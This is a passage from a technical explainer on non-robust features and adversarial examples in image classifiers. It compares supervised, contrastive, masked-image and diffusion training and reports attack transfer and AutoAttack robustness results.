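Supervised learning used the patterns in D_NR best, perhaps because a supervised classifier had supplied them. Li and colleagues therefore also made non-robust sets with each of the self-supervised networks, starting from random noise. Each column of the table shows results for one method that then learned from these sets. The figures are accuracies, not relative scores.

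| Network used to make the images | Supervised learning | Contrastive learning | Masked-image modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set worked best with the method that had produced it, although contrastive learning did almost as well on the masked-image set. The patterns in the contrastive set came from a network trained without labels and still led to 60.0% accuracy, so patterns of this type are not unique to supervised learning.

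The 18.7% in the same row is better evidence for Li and colleagues' view. Supervised learning reinforces any pattern that predicts the training labels, so the explanation about faint signals in label-free learning doesn't apply. Starting from photographs instead of noise raised the figure only to 22.2%. The supervised network may have fitted the altered images using some other detail that ordinary test images lack, or the patterns may indeed depend heavily on how a particular kind of network processes a picture. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. Earlier experiments with altered noise also gave poor results on CIFAR-10.

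*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proposed *implicit feature modification*, which alters a network's activations instead of the pixels during contrastive learning. The method strengthened the network's robust features but had no significant effect on its non-robust ones. This suggests that better performance on a new task doesn't always mean a network has stopped using non-robust features.

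### Attacks across learning methods

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with three different architectures but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when both were ResNets. This result is expected if networks that learn in different ways use different fragile features.

Part of this depends on how the attack is set up. In one test, a classifier built on a contrastive network got 78.5% of unaltered images right. An attack designed to raise the network's contrastive error, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, lowered accuracy only to 70.3%. The contrastive error involves random crops, colour changes and an extra layer that the classifier doesn't use. When the attack left these out, accuracy fell to 59.8%. It fell to 33.2% when the attack pushed the activations as far as possible from those of the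 original image, and to 0.8% when it targeted the classification error directly. Li and colleagues accept that the separation between methods is "not absolute".

Springer and colleagues' ImageNet experiments support the same conclusion. Images altered to fool a moderately robust ResNet-50 also fooled CLIP, which learned from written descriptions, far more often than images altered to fool a standard ResNet-50. Networks trained in very different ways can therefore share weaknesses that attacks on a standard classifier usually don't exploit.

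### Do robust features stay robust?

Li and colleagues also questioned the original finding that ordinary training on D_R gives a fairly robust network. They replaced PGD with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and is less likely to miss a change that fools the network. In the conference version of their paper, a network trained on D_R was only 3.65% accurate against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, and they concluded that the features in D_R were not robust at all.

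Li and colleagues later revised that figure to 18.9%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. They also report that accuracy under attack was 19.5% with random flips and crops during training and 8.2% without them. Their revised conclusion is limited to other learning methods, where the evidence is stronger. Networks that learned from D_R (images rebuilt to contain robust features) by one of the three self-supervised methods kept less than 3% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255, about the same as networks that had learned from ordinary images.
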